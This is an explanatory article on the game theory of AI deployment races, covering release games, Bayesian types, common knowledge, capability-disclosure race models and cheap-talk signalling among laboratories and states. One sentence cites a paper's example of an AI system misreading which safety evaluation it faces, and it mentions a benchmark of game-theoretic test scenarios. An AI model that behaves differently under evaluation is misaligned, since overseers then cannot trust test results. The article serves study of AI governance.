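# Private Information and Beliefs about Beliefs in Strategic AI Deployment

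## Deployment as a game: players, information and equilibrium

Strategic AI deployment is the problem of deciding when to put an AI system into use while rivals face the same decision. Deployment covers public release, use within the developer's own organisation, and use in state or military operations. Most of the tools for studying it come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. Deployment is hard to analyse because the players have different information. A laboratory knows its own safety test results and how impatient its investors are, but it can only guess at both for a competitor.

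The players are laboratories, which decide when to release a model; states, which decide how hard to push or restrain the laboratories; and armed forces, which decide when a system is fit for operations. Armed forces often buy these systems from the laboratories. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* mentions planned talks between US defence officials and the chief executive of the developer Anthropic about the scope of military use. Researchers designed most formal models to describe firms, and they extend them to states with some caution.

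Deploying early brings customers and revenue and, for a state, an edge in economic or military power. It also risks an accident with an incompletely tested system, and it may give attackers a tool before defenders are ready. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that chooses how long to give software defenders exclusive access to a new AI model before releasing it to everyone else. Waiting reduces the laboratory's sales, but it lets defenders patch vulnerabilities while attackers still work with the previous generation. The paper cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. In the paper's calibrated model, a period of defenders-only access is best for both the laboratory and the defenders. The capability figures behind that result come from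 a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The laboratory in that model has no competitor. If it had one, what it loses by waiting would depend on whether the competitor waited too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September 2026, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was talking about development, but the same reasoning applies to release. It combines a forecast (the rival will press on) with a claim about payoffs (falling behind would be ruinous), and someone could dispute either one.

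A version of the same reasoning appears in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company commits to delay developing and deploying its most capable models, as needed to contain catastrophic risk, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, it commits to delay until it matches their safety posture. The company adds that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, and that it may also pause in other circumstances. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says the company dropped its earlier, unconditional pledge because it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

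### The release game

A small example shows how the forecast affects the decision. Two developers, A and B, each have a system that is ready to ship but not fully tested. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to release now or wait for safety testing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
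| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers wait, they share the market and each offers a system it has tested. If only one releases, it wins most of the market, but the risk of an accident leaves it slightly worse off than if both had waited. The developer that waited loses its customers. If both release, they share the market and the risk of an accident. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and relative gaps matter.

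A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Both developers waiting is an equilibrium because a developer that released instead would get 3 rather than 4. Both releasing is also an equilibrium, since a developer that switched to waiting would drop from 2 to 0. Both developers prefer the first equilibrium, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will reach it.

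Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability p. A's expected payoff is then 4p from waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 from releasing. Waiting is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. If A thinks B is equally likely to wait or release, A should release, for an expected payoff of 2.5 rather than 2, even though A's favourite outcome is for both to wait.

In general, the threshold depends on *h*, the payoff a player loses by releasing when the rival waits (here 4 − 3 = 1), and *c*, the payoff it loses by waiting when the rival releases (here 2 − 0 = 2). Waiting is at least as good as releasing when p ≥ c/(c + h). If a greater accident risk cut the lone releaser's payoff from 3 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, h would rise to 2 and the threshold would fall to 1/2. A larger loss from waiting alone would raise the threshold.

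Commentators often describe the laboratories' position as a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, includes a clear example. An executive must choose between finishing the alignment work on a product and rushing it out, and the firm does best if it rushes while its competitor delays. Replacing the 3 in the table with 5 gives this game. A laboratory would then wait only if 4p ≥ 3p + 2, which no probability satisfies. In a prisoner's dilemma each side releases no matter what it expects the other to do, so private information about the rival hardly matters, and better forecasts cannot help.

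In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suggest that the right game depends on the size of the danger. In their model, two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" (roughly, keeping the frontier from running ahead of safety) are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The release game is a single choice rather than development over time, so it matches this model only loosely, but it belongs with the intermediate-risk case, where two self-interested firms can end up either racing or pacing.

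Public statements are weak evidence on this point. Several heads of US laboratories spoke in favor of a slower pace in September 2026, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that bound everyone. The two games differ in whether a player would wait without such a rule, given only a trustworthy forecast that the others would wait. Anthropic's conditional commitments suggest that it would, to the extent that it would keep them under pressure.

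### Types, priors and Harsanyi's lottery

So far we have taken p as given. Even if A knew that B's payoffs were those in the table, it would still have to work out which equilibrium B expects. Usually A doesn't know B's payoffs for certain. B may have found a flaw that it has told nobody about, or its next funding round may depend on a launch by spring. A's choice then depends on what it thinks B's payoffs are, what it thinks B believes about A's payoffs, and what it thinks B thinks A believes about B's. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called these first-, second- and third-order expectations, and blamed the infinite series they form for the slow progress until then of the theory of games with incomplete information.

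Harsanyi's solution, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968, was to treat uncertainty about the game as uncertainty about the outcome of a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a *type* for each player. A type is everything a player privately knows, which covers its payoffs, its resources and its beliefs about the other players. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the joint probabilities of the draw. The players therefore know the rules and are unsure only of each other's types, much as card players are unsure of each other's hands. In Harsanyi's vocabulary, this turns a game of *incomplete* information, in which some players do not know the rules or payoffs, into a game of complete but *imperfect* information, in which players know the rules but have not seen every earlier move, including moves by chance. Game theorists already had methods for analyzing the second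 kind of game.

Harsanyi's example was a price war between two firms that do not know each other's costs. Two chance events determine the firms' costs and finances, and two more determine how much each firm learns about its competitor. Each firm's type therefore includes its beliefs, and the endless series of expectations about expectations no longer has to be written out because the joint distribution already contains it.

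The lottery need not have taken place. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, points out that the same mathematics covers two situations, one in which chance made an opening move that some players observed better than others, and one in which the players just do not know what they face. Laboratories are in the second situation, so for them the lottery is a modelling device that keeps everyone's beliefs consistent with one another.

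The device assumes that all players start from the same joint probabilities (a *common prior*), and this assumption can fail. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give the example of an AI system that mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities, while the human who will decide on its deployment knows which test it is. The system is certain of a game that the human knows is the wrong one, so no common prior fits both players' beliefs.

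In Harsanyi's framework, a *prior* is the probability a player assigns before it learns anything private, and the player revises it using Bayes' rule. Suppose A thinks there is a 25 percent chance that B is a *committed releaser*, a developer that releases regardless of what its rival does. A then hears that B has hired a hall for a launch event, which committed releasers do 80 percent of the time and other developers do 40 percent of the time. Out of 100 developers like B, 20 would be committed releasers that hired a hall (25 × 0.8), and 30 would be other developers that hired one (75 × 0.4). A's revised probability that B is committed, its *posterior*, is therefore 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.

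A strategy in such a game is a rule that assigns an action to every type the player could have. The players' strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* when each type of each player does as well as it can, given the other player's strategy and its own beliefs about the other player's type.

### A rival that may be committed to release

Suppose each developer is independently a committed releaser with probability q, and is otherwise "ordinary", with the payoffs in the table. Is there an equilibrium in which ordinary developers wait?

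An ordinary A that expects ordinary Bs to wait meets a waiting rival with probability 1 − q. Its expected payoff is 4(1 − q) from waiting and 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q, from releasing. Waiting is at least as good when 4 − 4q ≥ 3 − q, so q can be at most 1/3. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, since the rival then waits with probability at least 2/3. At q = 0.2, waiting is worth 3.2 and releasing 2.8. At q = 0.4, waiting is worth 2.4 and releasing 2.6, so A releases. The news about the launch hall, which raised A's estimate of q from 25 to 40 percent, would have been enough to change its decision.

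If q is above one third, the only equilibrium is for everyone to release. Below that, waiting is also an equilibrium, so a low q makes waiting possible but does not guarantee it.

When q = 0.4, both developers are ordinary in 36 percent of pairings (0.6 × 0.6). Each would prefer that both wait, but both release because neither knows that the other is ordinary, and each gets 2 instead of 4. Neither has made a mistake, and their interests don't conflict as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

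Dropping the simplifying assumption that the developers' types are independent shows why Harsanyi wanted a *joint* distribution. Suppose chance makes both developers ordinary with probability 0.5 and both committed with probability 0.3, with 0.1 for each of the two mixed cases. An outsider would say that B is committed with probability 0.4, which is too high for waiting to be an equilibrium. But an ordinary A knows its own type, and given that type, the chance that B is committed is 0.1/0.6, or one in six, which is low enough. The pressures that make one developer rush, such as an overheated funding market, tend to affect the other too, so an ordinary A has evidence that B is ordinary as well. Outside analysts can therefore mispredict the players' behaviour even if they have the overall frequencies right.

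Real deployment decisions unfold over months, and players see some of one another's moves along the way. The equilibrium concept that fits this setting is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) defines it as a set of strategies together with a set of beliefs, one for every history a player might face. From each point onward, the strategy must be the best available given the beliefs. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule after any event that had a positive probability under the strategies. After an event that had zero probability, the rule would require dividing by zero, so the definition allows any belief. For example, if no developer ever publishes its test results in equilibrium and B suddenly does, A may take that as good news or bad. This freedom is one reason why games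 with signals tend to have many equilibria.

### Four kinds of not knowing

"Uncertainty" about AI covers several situations that affect a deployment game in different ways, and models go wrong when they mix them up.

Some uncertainty is shared by everyone, such as how often a new kind of system will fail badly once millions of people use it. Harsanyi removes shared unknowns at the outset by averaging over them. For example, the payoff of 3 for releasing alone could be the average of a four-in-five chance of 5 and a one-in-five chance of −5. More research might change that figure for both developers, but as long as they learn the same things, neither gains private information.

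Private information is a fact that one player knows and another doesn't, such as B's unpublished test results. Harsanyi gives the example of an army that does not know how many firearms the enemy has. He observes that one can describe this as ignorance of either what the enemy's actions would achieve or which actions the enemy can take, and that the analysis is the same either way.

Unobserved actions are a separate problem, because A might know everything about B's type and still not see whether B started using a new system internally last week. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's internal capability stays hidden for a fixed period. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Publishing a one-off audit would not solve this, since A needs to keep monitoring B.

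Finally, a player can be unsure what others believe. Suppose A is certain that B is ordinary, but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B takes A for a committed releaser. If B does believe this, B will release in self-defence. A therefore expects B to wait with probability at most 0.6. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so A releases. This can happen even if neither developer is a committed releaser.

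Players can sometimes reason about one another's beliefs without an unmanageable regress. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos study players who see all of one another's actions and each receive noisy private signals about one hidden fact, with the signals independent given that fact. Each player can work out its beliefs about the others' beliefs from public information and its own belief about the fact, so the chain stops at the second step. The result requires everyone to know how the signals arise and to see every action. These are strong assumptions for competing laboratories, and even stronger for rival states.

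### Common knowledge

In Harsanyi's lottery, "all of them know" means that the players know the joint probabilities, know that the others know them, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea, called common knowledge, its first full analysis in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. Game theorists usually take their definition from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. One ordinary way for two people to gain common knowledge of an event is to be present at it and see each other there. Two developers who sign a pledge at the same table have common knowledge of the signing, but they would not if each had learned of the other's signature from a private source.

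Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities for an event, but those probabilities are not common knowledge. There are four equally likely states of the world. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Person 2 can tell only whether it is the fourth. The event is "the first or the fourth", and the true state is the first. Person 1 gives the event a probability of 1/2, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But person 2 cannot rule out the third state, in which person 1 would not know whether person 2's figure was 1/3 or 1. Person 2 therefore does not know that person 1 knows person 2's figure.

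"Agreeing to Disagree" proves that people with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors are common knowledge. So if two laboratories openly and persistently disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, either they started from different priors or, as Aumann allowed, each suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning. Both explanations are plausible for AI, where there is little past experience to bring opinions closer together.

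In the release game, two developers who are both willing to wait may still fail to do so because of a gap high up in the chain of "knows that the other knows". The e-mail game and global games are two standard ways to formalize this.

Several questions follow from the game and its thresholds. Does learning more about one's own or a rival's capability make a rushed deployment more or less likely, especially when the developers are unequal? What can a player reveal about its type that a bluffer could not imitate? Why can two players who both want to wait fail to do so, and how quickly must each be able to detect a change in the other's plans? What happens when the players see the game differently, or do not reason as the theory assumes? When is a player with a temporary lead tempted to act? If software calculates the best choice from such a model and a person must approve it, how much should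 that person rely on the advice, and how will rivals interpret the arrangement?

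## Private knowledge of capability: when more information raises the risk

In the release game, A could not predict B because it did not know B's payoffs. A may also not know how good B's system is, or how good its own is. In the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where teams race to build the first powerful AI, the chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. One would expect more information to make everyone safer, since a developer that knows it is well ahead has time to test, and one that knows it is far behind has little reason to rush.

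The paper, published in *AI & Society* in 2016, is about development. It can be applied to deployment if "safety" means the testing a developer completes before release and "winning" means releasing first and taking the market.

### The race model

Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms all the teams equally.

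A successful win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is *enmity*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The upper limit μ measures how much capability matters compared with reducing safety precautions. If μ is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by giving up a little over a tenth of the safety scale. If μ is 10, even dropping all precautions will seldom change who wins.

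In equilibrium, no team can gain by cutting its safety slightly further. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, it may overtake a rival that would otherwise have just beaten it. That rival has the same safety level s, so overtaking it raises the team's payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. But the cut also adds a chance ε of disaster in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. How the gain compares with this added risk depends on what the teams know.

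If nobody knows any capability, every team chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Setting the gain, es/μ, equal to the cost, 1/n, gives

s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ is at least en.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses s = 0.75 and the risk is 25 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, safety becomes a function s(x) of that capability, x. Take two teams. A team with capability x beats any weaker rival, so it wins with probability x/μ. Cutting its safety by ε lets it pass rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher than its own, where s′ is the slope of the safety function. The balance is then es = x(1 − s′), which s = x/(1 + e) satisfies. For n teams the solution is

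s(x) = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), or 1 if x is at least e(n − 1) + 1.

Stronger teams are safer. Armstrong and colleagues find the overall risk by averaging 1 − s(x) over the winner's capability. With D = e(n − 1) + 1, the risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)D) if μ is below D, and Dⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise. In the two-team example, the stronger team's capability averages two thirds of μ, or 1, and it chooses a safety level of half its capability, so the risk is 50 percent.

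If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses its safety so that the runner-up has no reason to overtake. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. By losing it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e.

The average risk over the possible gaps is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. If μ is at least e, the average risk is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). In the example, it is about 52 percent.

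The formulas give these risks for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but the order of private and public knowledge changes.

### Weak winners and close rivals

When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams that win. A weak team rarely wins, and its precautions matter only if it does, so it loses very little by dropping them. Even mild enmity is then enough to make it reckless. Its recklessness leads to disaster only when its rivals are weak too.

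When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close rivals. Two strong teams will both cut corners if they know they are level, while two weak teams need not if there is a clear gap between them. Low enmity greatly reduces this danger, because the runner-up gains little by overtaking and the leader can take more precautions. This is why public capabilities are safer than private ones in the second row of the table.

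As the third row shows, public knowledge becomes the riskier condition once capability matters enough, that is, once μ is large enough. A weak team can win only if all the teams are weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, while the probability that the top two teams are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. According to the formulas, the switch happens at μ = 5/3 with two teams and an enmity of 0.5.

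Armstrong and colleagues cautiously conclude from this that teams should share information about their capabilities when both enmity and the importance of capability are low, and withhold it when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

Adding teams raises the risk if capabilities are unknown or public, but if each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on how much capability matters (μ). At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent when μ is 5. The risk falls in the second case because, when capability matters a lot and there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

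Policy can change enmity more easily than it can change μ, which depends mostly on the technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give a share τ of its prize to good causes. Firms consider this donation bad, but only a fraction w as bad as a disaster. The pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing, and it affects safety choices in the same way as multiplying enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). If the winner gives away half the prize and w is 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. At μ = 1.5, the risk then drops from 50 to 38 percent if each firm knows only its own capability, and from 52 to 36 percent if capabilities are public. The pledge reverses which condition is safer in this example, so the safest disclosure policy depends on what else the firms have agreed to.

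Information also makes the teams worse off on average. They have the same prospects before their capabilities are drawn, so their expected payoffs rise and fall with the winner's safety. In the first row of the table, each team's expected payoff is 0.375 if neither knows any capability, 0.25 if each knows its own, and 0.24 if both capabilities are public. But neither team would choose to stay ignorant. If one secretly learned its own capability while its rival kept choosing a safety level of 0.75, its expected payoff would rise from 0.375 to about 0.41.

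### When a small lead does not settle the race

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, however small the margin. That is a strong assumption about research, where luck plays a part, and about markets, where the first product does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. They study two states racing to put a dangerous military technology into use, and keep the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety. But the probability that state i beats state j is now

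e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms rather than enmity. Economists call this a logistic contest function. The parameter m is the race's *decisiveness*. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit the better performer always wins, and the 2013 model returns as a special case.

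Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states are more tempted to cut corners when a small gain in speed is likely to settle the race. When m is close to zero, both states choose full safety whether their capabilities are private or public. The risk is still no higher when neither state knows any capability, including its own, than when each state knows its own.

With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that public capabilities are riskier than private ones only when m is above about 6, and safer in less decisive races. The 2013 paper's warning against openness therefore applies only to races in which small leads are very valuable.

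In the decisive case with public capabilities, the runner-up lowers its safety until its score equals the leader's, and any further cut by either side would settle the race. Once luck also affects the outcome, a small cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so both states quickly become more careful. States that know they are far apart in capability have even less reason to compete. When capabilities are private, a weak state doesn't learn that the gap is wide, so it keeps taking risks. Luck also gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system. Risk therefore declines faster as m falls when capabilities are public than when they are private.

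The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the paper's condition for public capabilities to be riskier is that μ exceeds ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e), where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, μ would have to be above 2.84, which does not fit the value of 1.44 used in the paper's comparison. The cube looks like a misprint. Replacing it with a square makes the condition agree with the 2013 formulas whenever μ is at least 1 + e. At the values Emery-Xu and colleagues used, those formulas give nearly equal risks of about 49.5 percent. So any extra risk from publicity above m = 6 must shrink again as decisiveness becomes extreme.

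Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify, but suggest that it is high when players are confident about the remaining steps and low when they are still searching for a method that works. They also warn against hype, because players who wrongly believe that a race is decisive will cut corners needlessly.

Their other extension matters more for deployment. In the basic version only the winner deploys its system, so only the winner's safety counts. In practice, a laboratory that comes second usually releases too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the winner's safety a weight of γ and the loser's the remaining weight, and find that risk rises as the loser's weight grows. Each player's precautions slow only that player, while part of the benefit goes to its rival. If neither state knows any capability and the better performer always wins, their formula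 gives a risk of 20 percent when only the winner's safety counts and 56 percent when both count equally (with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9). At those values, no switch between private and public capabilities changes the risk as much.

### Missiles, satellites and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, which they sort by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap with a capable leader was large.

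The intercontinental missile race of the 1950s is an example of a race in which capabilities were private and the United States believed the gap was large. In October 1957 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Believing it was behind, the United States built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. On this reading, the Soviet bluff backfired because it came without proof, whereas a demonstrated lead might have discouraged the Americans.

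Sputnik is the paper's example of a small gap that became public. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the US satellite programme before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then gave the programme new urgency, and the first US satellite went up four months later. South Africa is the example of a small gap that stayed private. It secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without setting off a race among its rivals. The paper's examples of a large public gap are states such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical capability to build nuclear weapons but held back under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

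These cases show how the mechanisms could work but do not test them, since only one case was chosen for each combination and each has other explanations. The missile case fits worst. In the model, a player with private information knows its own capability and the range its rival's was drawn from, whereas the Air Force was wrong about the Soviet Union. The United States also went from 40 missiles in 1961 to over 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered the truth. South Africa was hardly level with a superpower in any usual sense. The accounts also do not measure how much safety each government gave up, which is what the model is about.

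A fifth example, the atomic bomb, concerns decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries went on publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States was soon spending heavily and in secret. It went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. One would expect this pattern if m had risen, but the United States had also entered a world war in the meantime, so enmity had risen too.

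### How information can hurt the player who has it

A lone decision-maker never loses by receiving free information, since it can ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. This argument fails in a game because other players respond to what they think the informed player knows.

In the release game, for example, suppose the 3 that A gets by releasing alone is an average. The true payoff is equally likely to be 5 or 1, and A could find out which by running a market test. Without the test, A compares 4 from waiting with an average of 3 from releasing, and both developers waiting is an equilibrium worth 4 to each.

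Now suppose A runs the test, and B knows this but does not see the result. If the figure is 5, A does better by releasing, no matter what B does. B therefore expects A to wait with probability at most 1/2. This is below the threshold of 2/3, so B releases. A then releases even if the figure is 1, because waiting alone is worth 0. Both release, and A gets 2 instead of 4.

If A had run the test without B suspecting it, A would have released when the figure was 5 and waited when it was 1, for an average of 4.5. The test result is worth half a point to A, but A loses far more than that if B knows A has it, and would lose just as much if B mistakenly believed A had run the test. A would accept some loss to prove that it had not looked, if it could find a way.

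The classic example in economics is Jack Hirshleifer's, from 1971. Two farmers know that a flood will ruin one of their fields, but not whose. Each would agree to share the loss. If a forecaster first announces which field will flood, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to agree, so neither can insure against the flood. Judged before the announcement, the forecast makes both farmers worse off, even though it is accurate and free.

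In contests with a single winner, the effect of information also depends on who else receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI adviser that both an attacker and a defender trust. In some symmetric zero-sum games (games in which one side's gain is the other's loss), advice about the situation would help the defender if no one else received it, but no advice can help once both sides hear it. Partial disclosure can sometimes avoid this problem. In one of the paper's games, telling both sides everything leaves the defender's expected payoff at 1/2, while telling them only a selected part raises it to 3/4. Deployment is not zero-sum, since both developers lose from an accident, but a regulator also has options between publishing every test result and publishing none.

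Private knowledge can also be an advantage. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two equally rational players who repeat the same game many times. At least one of them does not fully know the game's payoffs. The benchmark for each player is the payoff it could get by committing to the best possible strategy and letting the other respond. If one player knows the game perfectly, there is always an equilibrium in which that player reaches its benchmark, and in some games the less informed player never does. When both start out uncertain, the player with poorer information sometimes reaches its benchmark while the better-informed one does not, because the structure of the game lets the less informed player learn the rest faster.

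### What the race models assume

In both race models, each player's capability is an independent draw from a distribution that the players know. But AI laboratories buy similar chips and read the same papers, so their capabilities are probably correlated. This would make close races more common, and a laboratory that knew its own capability could infer much about its rival's. Private information would then have effects more like those of public information, with the dangers of a close race and less of the uncertainty that restrains a strong team.

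Risk is lowest when teams do not know even their own capability, but this condition is hard to reach. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013, arguing that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on what real states know. A developer deciding whether to release a finished system has already tested it, so the realistic comparison for deployment is between private and public knowledge of capability, and the models do not show that either is safer in general.

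Trading safety for speed one for one is partly a choice of units, because μ sets the scale, but keeping that rate constant is a substantive assumption. If the first weeks of testing catch most of the serious flaws and later weeks catch few, a developer under pressure would drop the later weeks first, and moderate competition would do less harm than the formulas imply. If testing also improves the product, some of it doesn't slow the developer down.

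Both models also treat the race as a single choice, so no one can see a rival speed up and react. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capability makes pacing harder to sustain, so a policy of secrecy that looks safer in a one-shot race might undermine an agreement to go slowly.

Disclosing a capability level also differs from disclosing the methods used to reach it, although a single publication often does both. *IAEA Solution* (2022) finds conditions under which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard so that the laggard stays out of the race. This can work even when neither side can verify the other's compliance, but it depends critically on the size of the gap between them.

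Later one-shot models focus on the competition itself. In *Competitively irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it against one another. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the technology less powerful. In every equilibrium without randomised choices, all players adopt the same restrictions, even if some care much more than others about avoiding a catastrophe. A player who learned that a rival is privately cautious would therefore learn little about how safe the rival's system will be.

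*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the trade-off between safety and speed with a budget of scarce resources, which firms divide between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. In the 2013 model, extra teams could reduce the risk, but only when each team knew its own capability and μ was high, so this exception is a weak basis for policy.

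Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value to a firm of achieving artificial general intelligence becomes negative, yet firms keep racing. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at this number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on safety alongside capability.

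The race models of 2013 and 2023 cannot represent this situation because somebody always wins in them, and their payoffs don't include an outcome in which nobody builds the system. Dziuda argues that firms would keep racing because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A firm in that position could learn that the race was a bad bet for everyone and still have no reason to leave it.

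## Signals, disclosure and bluff: what players can credibly reveal

The race models compare the case where capabilities are public with the case where they are private, and take each case as given. In practice, each developer decides what to tell its rivals, and some have reason to lie. Whether a rival should believe a developer depends on what a deceptive developer would gain by saying or doing the same thing, and on what it would have to give up to do so.

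### Why "we will wait" proves little

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and nobody can check it. If A announces before the release game that it will wait, it wants B to believe the announcement whatever it plans to do. Being believed raises A's payoff from 0 to 4 if it waits and from 2 to 3 if it releases. A would say the same thing either way, so B learns nothing about A's plan.

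Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about two hunters who do best if both hunt stag, but who each prefer the other to hunt stag even when they plan to catch rabbits themselves. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example to distinguish two properties of a message. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the release game, "We will wait" is self-committing, because A's best reply to a waiting B is to wait, but it is not self-signalling. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where releasing alone has a payoff of 5, the message is neither, and talk cannot help.

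Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. They point out that competition law discourages rival firms from discussing prices, even though an invitation to collude has the same weakness as the hunter's promise. They add that experiments generally support this restriction. They also cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk did better than is theoretically possible for players who lie whenever it benefits them, which suggests that some people tell the truth even when they have a reason not to.

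An announcement that A will wait may persuade B to wait too, even if B thinks A could be lying. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to wait or release. B also thinks a developer that plans to wait always says so, while one that plans to release falsely says it will wait 40 percent of the time. After hearing the announcement, B puts the chance that A will wait at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 percent. This is above the threshold of two thirds, so B waits. If A expects this, it has a reason to keep its word.

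Changing the payoffs could make the announcement credible even among habitual liars. Suppose the law put the whole cost of an early accident on a developer that released alone, reducing its payoff from 3 to 1. A developer planning to release would then prefer that B release too, so it would no longer want B to think it was going to wait.

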